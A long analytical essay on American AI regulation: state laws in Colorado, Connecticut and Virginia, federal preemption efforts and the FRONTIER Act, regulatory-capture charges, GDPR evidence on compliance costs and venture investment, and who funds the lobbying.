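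Weiser's office revised the draft on 6 October and adopted a standard the Chamber preferred for when software "materially influences" a decision. Under the revision, a firm is presumed to have relied on the software if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision matched it. In his *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a manager may reach the same conclusion for her own reasons. He is right that a match doesn't prove reliance, but the firm can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which the rejected applicant doesn't have.

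He asked for a year's delay and an analysis of what the rules would cost. Weiser's office had made only a non-binding offer to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". At the hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their complaint was reasonable, because a firm that first reads the rules in December can't easily design a process for them that month. An accounting firm with 12 employees can't pay a law firm to prepare for several possible versions, as a large bank can.

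EPIC and two other consumer groups argued instead that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Even Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm for employers, noted that stricter disclosure rules for developers could help employers decide which tools to buy.

### Virginia's veto and Connecticut's second thoughts

Virginia's legislature passed a comparable bill, HB 2094, in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. Unlike Newsom, he made the small-business argument, objecting that the bill would most burden smaller firms and start-ups without large legal departments. Polis had expressed a similar worry ten months earlier, but he signed Colorado's bill and then spent two years getting the law rewritten. Youngkin's veto immediately spared small firms all of the Virginia bill's requirements, and left job applicants and tenants with the discrimination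 laws they already had.

Connecticut took longest to decide. In an interview quoted in AFSA's letter, Lamont said he opposed the 2024 bill because it was hard to regulate something people were only beginning to understand and because "you shouldn't have one state doing it". His worries about innovation stalled the effort again before SB 5 became law in 2026. CCIA, which was campaigning against state AI laws around the country, had written to request a veto.

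Part of the explanation is that Lamont's objection had weakened. In 2024 Connecticut and Colorado would have been alone, but by 2026 California and New York had passed frontier AI laws and Colorado was rewriting its own law. Connecticut's text had also changed since the 2024 bill, which was identical to Colorado's. In September comments, Crenshaw complained that Colorado's definitions were broader than those in Connecticut's law on automated decisions, so within months of CCIA's request another business lobby was citing Connecticut as the more moderate example. It is hard to say whether other states' actions or the narrower wording mattered more to Lamont.

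One of the new duties, which began on 1 October 2026, requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs. Mills reports that the disclosure must appear in the notices that the federal WARN Act requires before mass layoffs. That act generally applies only to employers with at least 100 workers, so small firms don't need an exemption from this duty.

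## The attempt to override state AI laws

By the summer of 2026, a company that trained large models and also sold hiring software faced different laws in California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut. Industry groups had fought those laws one state at a time, and since 2025 they have also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws.

### Fifty sets of rules

The patchwork argument is roughly the small-business argument applied to fifty states' laws at once. Suppose that following one state's AI law costs any company $10,000 a year (an invented figure). Fifty such laws would cost $500,000, a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $2 million in sales but a trivial sum for Google. A single, equally expensive federal law would cut the start-up's bill to $10,000. The American Innovators Network, whose partners include a16z and Y Combinator, made this case in *AIN Calls on Senators to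 Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, writing that start-ups on a "paper-thin budget" faced "50 different sets of rules" and that this was holding the country back in its race with China.

Crenshaw reported for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. This figure measures concern rather than actual costs, and some of the laws may not apply to the owners who worry about them.

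Supporters of state laws usually reply that most of them exempt small firms. This is true of the frontier laws, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue, but less true of laws on how businesses use AI. Colorado dropped its small-firm exemption in the 2026 rewrite, and New York's rent law can apply to an owner of three flats. The best example for the patchwork argument is a six-person start-up that sells hiring software nationwide, which has to track several states' rules.

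Such a start-up can sometimes save money by following the strictest rule everywhere, as large developers can with incident reports. This doesn't work when obeying one law means breaking another. Industry groups often warn of such conflicts but seldom name the laws involved.

The other reply is that if Congress overrides the state laws and adds no duties of its own, the start-up will have no AI-specific rules to follow, rather than a single national set. General laws on fraud and discrimination would usually still apply, but they did not require anyone to explain an automated rejection or publish a safety framework, which is why states had written new laws.

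### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

House Republicans made the first serious attempt in 2025, when they put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's tax and spending bill. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority but keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget, so it was poorly suited to a ban on state laws.

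The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, described how Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to make it comply with Senate rules. His first version mentioned federal broadband grants but would have bound even states that didn't take the money. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied enforcement more closely to the grants. The bill added $500 million to the programme, but the think tank argued that a state with AI laws could have risked losing its share of the full $42.5 billion. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters also renamed the ban a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted generally applicable laws.

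Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published a *List of Supporting Organizations* for the proposal, with 41 entries including a16z, Google and Meta. a16z arguably counts twice, since the American Innovators Network, which it backs, has its own entry. The list also includes the National Apartment Association, two other property groups, and the National Retail Federation, which later sued over New York's pricing disclosure law. Landlords and retailers use pricing software, and a broad ban on state AI laws could have protected them from laws about it. The NFIB, the main small-business lobby, is not on the list, although nearly 200 state and local chambers of commerce share one entry.

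On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because Republicans had written the ban and defended it for weeks. Most of its backers must have voted to remove it, presumably because they could see it had lost. The Alliance for the Future, which was on the committee's list, called the outcome a serious loss for the country's long-term competitiveness.

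### The $600 billion estimate

Backers of preemption soon tried again. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and StateScoop reported that House Republican leaders were trying to add a ban to the annual defence bill. On 28 November CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He wanted Congress's official cost estimates to include the savings. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

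Most of the total is extra tax revenue, which Wagener calculated like this:

1. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, forecast that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year.
2. Wagener phased the gain in evenly, starting with 0.15 percent in 2026. Over ten years it comes to about $3.2 trillion.
3. Federal revenue averages 17.3 percent of GDP, and 17.3 percent of $3.2 trillion is $561 billion.

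The other $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. The federal government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20 percent and that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent saving, which he expected contractors to pass on in full.

The table shows what happens to the $600 billion when one assumption is halved and the rest stay the same.

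| Assumption | Value used | Total if halved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's GDP gain that depends on preemption | 100 percent | $320 billion |
| AI's GDP gain by 2035 | 1.5 percent | $320 billion |
| Share of extra GDP that reaches the Treasury | 17.3 percent | $320 billion |
| Rise in contractors' use of AI | 20 percent | $580 billion |
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 15 percent | $580 billion |
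| Spending on professional services | $1.3 trillion | $580 billion |
| Share of savings that contractors pass on | 100 percent | $580 billion |

The first assumption matters most and is the hardest to defend. The Penn Wharton forecast, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, covers the effect of AI as a whole. Wagener credited all of that effect to preemption, which assumes that AI would otherwise add nothing to GDP before 2036. His own argument is more cautious, since he claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window. The assumption also conflicts with his productivity figure, because the workers who were already 15 percent more productive became so without preemption.

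The 20 percent figure can make the two halves consistent. If AI adds 1.5 percent to GDP under state laws and preemption increases that gain by a fifth, the extra tax is about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion, a quarter of the headline figure. Even this total is generous to CCIA, because Wagener gave no evidence for the 20 percent.

He called his estimate conservative because he had used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. The forecast was the lowest, but the choice of forecast has little to do with state laws. With the Goldman Sachs forecast from the same list, his method would produce about $3.8 trillion in tax revenue with no change in the state laws. Six months earlier, in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the total savings at up to $269 billion. The tax portion nearly tripled between the two estimates,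 from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because he switched forecasts.

Wagener counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted, but the calculation uses neither number. It also leaves out any benefits of the laws, such as preventing fraud or accidents. Most of the total comes from effects on the wider economy, as with the $96 billion encryption estimate of 1998. Some state laws probably do slow the adoption of AI, and a useful estimate would start with one of those laws and measure how much it slows adoption.

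### An order, a framework and a bill

The defence bill went ahead without the ban, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the broadband money that isn't for building networks.

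An order can do this much because the president directs federal lawyers and has some control over grants. It can't cancel a state law on its own, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

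The White House also needed Congress to override state AI laws. On 20 March 2026 it published a legislative framework in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would require a bipartisan deal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just proposed one in a June draft that combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws.

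More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress on 16 June to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge also opposed the draft because it thought the override would stop states from passing even light transparency rules.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would override state rules only on frontier developers' transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Public Knowledge then endorsed it, as Trahan's office announced in *ICYMI*. But the override no longer had an end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to that, and also that the bill would override state laws immediately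 while the federal system of auditors would take years to build.

Unlike the moratorium, this bill would have replaced the state laws it overrode with federal requirements. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state frontier laws includes.

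The bill's thresholds differed from the states', though. Its "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion of spending on AI development, both over three years. California requires a safety framework from a laboratory with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years. The July bill would have overridden that duty without replacing it, because the laboratory's spending is below the $1 billion threshold. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion of AI spending over three years would have gained a duty that no state imposes on it.

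The hiring-software start-up would have gained very little. The bill preserves state laws on how businesses use AI, including the kind that Colorado passed, and covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which exempts nearly everyone else. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised it for focusing on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those companies can afford to track three state laws. Supporters of preemption often cited start-ups, but the version with the best chance of passing would mostly have simplified compliance for the largest developers.

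### Regulatory capture

By early December 2026 the leaders of some of those developers had asked for much stricter federal rules. Dario Amodei's proposals included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser and one of the moratorium's listed supporters, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

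Regulatory capture occurs when a dominant company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors rather than to protect the public from harm. The small-business argument ends with the claim that rules reduce the number of small competitors and protect the largest companies. The charge of regulatory capture adds that the dominant company intended this. Some people who want regulation are also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but didn't want him to set the terms, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

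Amodei had already answered the general charge in August. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", often by exempting firms below a revenue or spending threshold. In a post that The Code archived, he also argued that fair institutions can spread power out, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

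The exemptions work well for firms that will stay small, but they do less for a company about to cross the threshold, which would pay for the same audits as Anthropic with less revenue. A power to block releases would also burden companies that publish open models, as SB 1047 would have, more than Anthropic, which keeps its best models on its own servers. The compulsory wait, by contrast, would most burden the company whose models contribute most to building their successors, which would probably include Anthropic, and it would give rivals time to catch up. A company designing rules purely to protect its lead would therefore be unlikely to propose it.

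Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks preferred to let product liability discipline AI companies, without any system of government approval. Liability gives incumbents no regulator to influence, but it acts mainly after someone is hurt, and in Colorado the technology lobby had rejected a deal largely over liability.

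### A floor and a new Congress

On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that changed its override to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. Under this version, California would still require the laboratory with $600 million in revenue to have a framework. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

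A federal floor removes much of what the industry wanted from preemption. The remaining patchwork of state laws might be thin at first, because the federal bill already includes audits and incident reports. But the companies would have accepted federal duties without a promise that states would stop adding their own. Even when Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the July version, CCIA was not among them.

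Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), which predicted that the midterms would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. That standard may not be Trahan's, because House Democrats were already divided in June between her compromise and a broader plan of their own, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress unless it passes first, and any successor will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump has asked for a minimally burdensome standard, but the new majority has little reason to give him one that also cancels state laws.

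The executive order remains in force, so the Justice Department can keep challenging state AI laws in court. The main duties of New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's rewritten law begin on 1 January 2027, a few days before the new Congress meets.

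## Are the claims true?

All three arguments depend on factual claims that anyone can check, whoever pays to spread them. American AI laws have produced little evidence so far, because Colorado's 2024 law never took effect and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Most of the useful evidence comes from older rules, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

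### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose a rule costs every firm $100,000 a year (an invented figure), mostly for a lawyer and someone to keep records. That is 10 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million and 0.02 percent for one that earns $500 million. The last column of the table shows the effect of exempting firms with less than $5 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
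|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 0 |
| $4 million | 2.5% | 0 |
| $6 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption fully protects the smallest firms, but it shifts the heaviest burden to firms just above the revenue cutoff. It also gives a firm with $4.9 million in revenue a reason not to grow, since another $100,000 in sales would bring $100,000 in compliance costs.

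American firms as a whole show roughly this pattern. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, uses job descriptions and pay data to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill goes to compliance. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47 percent greater than at the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than at the largest. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the average share is between 1.3 and 3.3 percent, and the pattern results from fixed costs combined with lighter rules for small firms.

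These figures probably understate the burden on the smallest firms. They exclude outside lawyers and accountants, and an owner who fills in forms at the weekend may not be on the payroll. That may be why the SBA's paperwork figures show small firms worse off than large ones. The SBA's definition of a small firm also includes many near the peak.

Whether the small-business argument is true depends mostly on how large a firm must be before a rule applies to it. The main duties in the frontier laws start at $500 million in revenue, so compliance would have to cost $50 million a year to take 10 percent of the smallest fully covered firm's revenue. Colorado's rewritten law has no size exemption, so its fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, though those costs may be low.

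Opponents have sometimes disregarded the thresholds. *The Case Against SB 1047*, a 2024 Gradient Flow newsletter article, listed the bill's thresholds and then warned of excessive burdens on start-ups and smaller companies. It also argued that the rules for fine-tuning runs costing more than $10 million could exclude all but the largest organisations from such work, though the price already excludes most smaller organisations.

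### A civil-liberties group's version

EFF, the digital-rights group, made a much better small-business argument against another California bill, AB 412. The amended version it criticised required developers to list the works in their training data that were registered, preregistered or indexed with the U.S. Copyright Office. They also had to help rights holders create digital "fingerprints" of those works, though EFF said no standards existed for doing this.

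The penalty was up to $1,000 a day for each violation, so one violation that lasted a year could cost $365,000. A two-person start-up building an open-source chatbot would have had the same duties as Google or Meta. The exemption for noncommercial work covered only academic and government institutions, which left out hobbyists and independent researchers.

EFF's claim about AB 412 holds up because the bill had no size threshold and the work it required depended on the amount of training data. A small team that trains a model on millions of web pages would have to check as many pages as a large company using the same data. EFF concluded that the bill would build a "regulatory moat" around the largest companies. That is also what a16z concluded about SB 1047, but in AB 412's case the bill's text supports the conclusion.

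EFF also objected on copyright grounds. It considers AI training very likely to be lawful fair use and wanted the federal courts to settle the question. A size threshold would have addressed its objection about small developers but not the copyright one. Supporters of AB 412 can fairly reply that many illustrators and songwriters are small businesses too, and can't defend their rights without knowing who used their work.

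### What the GDPR did to small firms

The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people the right to see, correct and delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of global revenue, whichever is larger. The law makes few concessions to small firms, so it is a good test of what happens without a size exemption.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most dramatic estimate. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Using a model of the market, it estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

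The study's weakness is its lack of a control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left the store. In each of six distant countries, including Japan and India, the share was between 37.7 and 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had affected developers worldwide.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers a simpler explanation. In December 2017 Google announced that apps in its store would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed many that did not. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its App Store stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018.

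Janßen and colleagues pointed out that 29.7 percent of apps asking for sensitive data left Google's store within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of other apps. This would be good evidence for their explanation if Google had not also been removing apps that broke its own privacy rules. Those removals are less likely to explain the fall in launches, because launches in Apple's store also fell by about half.

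A survey of 650 German developers suggests a smaller effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR probably reduced the number of apps, but by less than a third. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of total usage, but some of the apps never launched might have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent.

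There is better evidence that the law helped the largest companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites, which buy services such as advertising and visitor statistics from outside vendors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 and persisted only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely.

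The effect on profits also seems to have been temporary. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU and compared industries that sold more to European consumers with those that sold less. Profits fell by 2.1 percent at the more exposed technology firms, but sales did not fall, and the effect on profits faded after a year. Across all industries, they found no significant effect. Small firms did worse than large ones when size was measured by employees or assets, but not when it was measured by sales. The researchers urged caution about this result because their database contains relatively few small firms.

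Their 2022 draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, reported much larger effects, with profits falling 8 percent across the whole sample and almost twice that at small technology companies. Amazon's European website cites a report that uses the 8 percent figure. Anyone who quotes that figure should mention that the published estimate is about a quarter as large and covers only technology firms.

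One study of the GDPR can be cited as evidence of either a large or a small burden on firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. European firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent, as if the price of data had risen by 22 percent. Their total costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*, reported that the law worked like a 25 percent tax on data for the smallest firms in the sample. Demirer suggested that legislators consider exemptions based on size.

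None of these studies measured the benefits of privacy, so they can't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost. But the GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, so its effects are a reasonable guide to a law such as Colorado's, which can reach any employer or landlord that uses AI to make decisions. The same effects are a poor guide to SB 53, whose main duties cover only a few very large developers.

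The vendor study also suggests that an exemption may not stop small vendors from losing customers. When websites became worried about the law, they were more likely to keep the vendors they already considered safe. An employer in Colorado who has to explain rejections to applicants may likewise prefer Workday's software to a six-person start-up's. If the legislature exempted the start-up from documenting its product, the employer would have even more reason to avoid the start-up.

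### Did the money move?

Opponents of technology rules can cite fairly good evidence that European privacy rules affected investment. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019, so that any rise or fall common to both would cancel out. After the GDPR took effect, European ventures made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 30 percent for ventures up to three years old, and it was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

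In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent. Deals by European investors fell by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. Americans also joined more deals that Europeans led, which offset part of the loss. A group called Data Catalyst supported two of the researchers.

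In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on data with industries that do not. This is a better test because a general European slump would affect both. In the European industries most exposed to the law, they found a 19.2 percent relative decline in funding rounds with American but no European investors.

These percentages measure Europe's decline relative to the United States, which can be larger than Europe's own loss. If each has 100 deals a month and ten move from Europe to America, Europe has 90 and America 110. That is a relative decline of about 18 percent, although Europe lost only 10 percent of its deals. If investors did move their money, as the competitiveness argument predicts, the percentages overstate what Europe lost.

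These findings are also about deals, and they don't show that companies left. Jia and colleagues warned that promising start-ups might relocate in the long run, but that was a forecast. Moving alone would not have freed a company from the GDPR, which covers firms anywhere that target European consumers. Nor would leaving California alone free a company from a state law that covers everyone who does business there. Nous Research had begun to leave California, but one company doesn't establish a trend.

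### Bradford's "false choice"

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the EU that its digital rules had left it "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). The gap he described is real. European companies make up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies make up 73 percent. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, cites these figures but rejects his explanation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, gives four other causes:

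- Europe's digital market is still divided, which makes it hard for a company to grow across the continent.
- Its capital markets are underdeveloped, so growing companies struggle to raise money.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks.
- The EU has no active policy for attracting foreign engineers.

In a later summary, Bradford added Europe's less flexible labour markets to the list of problems. She concludes that governments can regulate technology companies without giving up innovation, provided they fix these other problems.

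A rough calculation supports her on the size of the gap. Over about a decade, venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. The GDPR applied for only part of that time, but even if it had cut European investment by 26 percent for the whole decade, Europe's figure without the law would have been about 0.27 percent, still well under half of America's.

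But regulation still has costs. The venture studies suggest that the GDPR reduced the supply of American capital, which would have worsened one of the problems that Bradford blames instead of regulation. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, named both weak venture capital and regulatory burdens as causes of the gap in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Bradford is convincing when she argues that rules did not create Europe's technology gap, but less so when she treats their costs as minor. Losing a fifth of its foreign-led deals to a rule would be a serious loss for a country, even if it had bigger problems.

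*Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the European regulation research centre CERRE, takes a position between the two, concluding that the effect of rules on innovation depends on their design. Strict rules helped some European chemical and green-technology firms, which were already good at what the rules rewarded. In digital technology, Europe often exported its rules without producing globally competitive companies. The conclusion is sensible, but it makes the effect of any new law hard to predict.

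European officials have meanwhile moved some way towards Draghi's view. World Commerce Review's *The EU's digital deregulation push* explains that EU digital laws mostly impose limits before any harm occurs, while American regulators tend to wait for evidence of harm. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, and were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed to postpone them by up to sixteen months and to extend some concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

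The Commission argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and that simpler rules would cut costs and help European firms compete. Even a firm supporter of the AI Act could accept the first argument. The proposal shows that officials found the second, the competitiveness argument, persuasive. It does not show that the AI Act had driven anyone away, and the Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun. The concession for larger firms has better support, since Trebbi and Zhang found that mid-sized firms bore the heaviest compliance burden.

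### Why lost sales overstate the loss

Opponents often measure competitiveness by lost sales, as the encryption industry did in the 1990s. *Export Controls* (Elwell 2000), a Congressional Research Service report, explains why lost sales exaggerate the harm to a country.

Suppose a company loses $100 million in exports because of a rule. Its engineers and equipment will make other products, or the same product for customers at home, and these are worth somewhat less. If the new output is worth $85 million, the country has lost $15 million. The company itself may lose much more, which is why it lobbies so hard against the rule.

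Elwell drew on studies of other trade restrictions and judged that the national loss was probably between 5 and 35 percent of lost sales. An earlier study had estimated that American export controls of all kinds cost $10 billion to $40 billion in sales, which implies a national loss of $0.5 billion to $14 billion, or at most 0.2 percent of GDP. Elwell thought $2 billion to $4 billion most likely, and he expected the bills to loosen encryption controls to have only a modest effect on the national economy. The Economic Strategy Institute's 1998 estimate of up to $96 billion over five years, for encryption alone, looks high beside these numbers, though it also counted wider effects on the economy.

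The best reply to Elwell is that companies leading a technology need large markets to pay for their research, so lost exports today may mean fewer inventions later. He accepted that these later losses could be several times larger than the immediate ones, but considered the evidence for them weak. American output per person had grown by about 1.8 percent a year for 125 years, despite many changes in trade policy.

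His reasoning also assumes that people and money stay in the country, so it is a good answer to warnings that engineers will leave California for Texas, but a weaker one to warnings that they will move abroad. It doesn't address the claim that China would gain a military advantage from leading in AI, because nobody can measure that harm in sales.

### Three claims inside "banning math"

People who say that a rule bans math may mean that nobody can enforce it, that it restricts speech, or that it draws an arbitrary line. Each claim is true for some technologies but not others.

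The mathematician Daniel Mathews, answering Malcolm Turnbull in 2017, wrote that no law can make properly encrypted messages readable, but that a law that tried to would in practice make companies weaken their encryption or install a way around it. A government can enforce such a law against a company with offices and customers, as Apple's withdrawal of a feature in Britain shows, but not against a free program that people have already copied.

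Pricing software is easy to regulate by comparison, because a vendor like RealPage has contracts, clients and a head office. Officials would struggle to find a landlord who asks a chatbot what rent to charge, but these laws aren't mainly aimed at such landlords.

In an interview that a16z published on 19 June 2024, Midha said that SB 1047's liability rules would drive AI development "underground or offshore". Training a frontier model underground is unlikely at present, because even ten chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^26 operations. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten worried about the day when people could train powerful models at home. For ten chips to finish in a year, each would have to be about 300 times faster, which would take about seventeen years if chip speed doubled every two years. The argument is correct about models that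 developers have already published, because no law can retrieve every copy.

The free-speech claim is strongest for source code such as Bernstein's, which people publish for others to read. It is weaker for pricing recommendations, though Judge Caproni gave them some protection in the RealPage case.

Midha came close to a speech argument when he described AI models as tools that give people more efficient ways to express themselves. That is true of the people who use a model, but it is weaker support for treating the model itself as speech, because a model consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads the way they read source code. A ban on publishing a model would raise a serious speech question, because researchers do share models to study them. The frontier laws that passed mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. A company could call that compelled speech,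 as NetChoice did in New York, but that objection has little to do with mathematics.

**Arbitrary lines.** In the same interview, Midha called it "completely flawed" to tie a law to a fixed number of operations. The interviewer added that a Macintosh G4 computer from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under SB 1047's parameters, and Midha called this "a great historical example". It is a poor example because the interviewer described the threshold as operations per second, while the bill counted the total operations used to train a model. A Macintosh G4 performed roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about 3 billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26.

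The example does show that fixed limits can go out of date. American export rules in the 1990s limited the speed of computers that companies could sell abroad, and home computers caught up with the limit. Limits on the length of encryption keys had the same problem. Legislators can solve it by updating the number. The PROTECT Act, one of the Senate's encryption bills, set a line at 64 bits and provided for regular reviews. But legislators often forget to update such limits. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter noted that a $10,000 limit in American financial surveillance rules has stayed the same since 1970, when it was worth about $80,000 in today's money.

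Laws on pricing software mostly avoid numerical thresholds, so critics object to other distinctions, such as the one between public and private data. That distinction has a clear reason, since pooled private data is what lets competing landlords track each other's discounts.

The compute threshold is harder to defend. One commenter compared it to a limit on enriched uranium, but a fixed limit suits uranium because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't change as technology improves. The number of operations needed to train a dangerous AI model falls as training methods improve, so legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep the risk constant. But as computing gets cheaper, they would have to raise it to spare small firms. One number can't do both, so the later laws added a revenue test to protect small firms. That lets legislators lower the compute threshold when they need to, though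 California's committee on SB 53 would probably still hear that lowering it would crush start-ups.

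## Who pays for the arguments

Technology companies and their investors fund most of the groups that have made the three arguments about AI, and they now fund some of the groups that argue against them. Funding largely determines how often legislators hear each argument, though anyone can check a claim about a legal threshold without knowing who made it.

### From a donor to a legislator

Money usually passes through at least one organisation before it funds an advertisement, a letter or a meeting in a legislator's office, and the information available to the public changes along the way.

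| Step | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| A donor pays a group | A super PAC must name the donor. A 501(c)(4) generally need not. Trade associations often list their members but rarely what each one pays. |
| The group pays another group | A nonprofit's tax return lists its larger grants, but often appears a year or so later. |
| A group buys an advertisement | The advertisement usually carries the group's name, and Meta's public library of political advertisements gives rough sums. |
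| A group writes a letter | The letter names its signatories but need not mention their funders. |
| A lobbyist meets a legislator | In California, groups report their total lobbying costs and the bills they worked on, but not the cost of each bill. |

Tax returns can reveal who funds an advocacy group, but they come too late to inform most votes. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, found in new filings that the trade association NetChoice supplied $580,000 of the roughly $740,000 that the advocacy group Patriot Voices raised in 2024.

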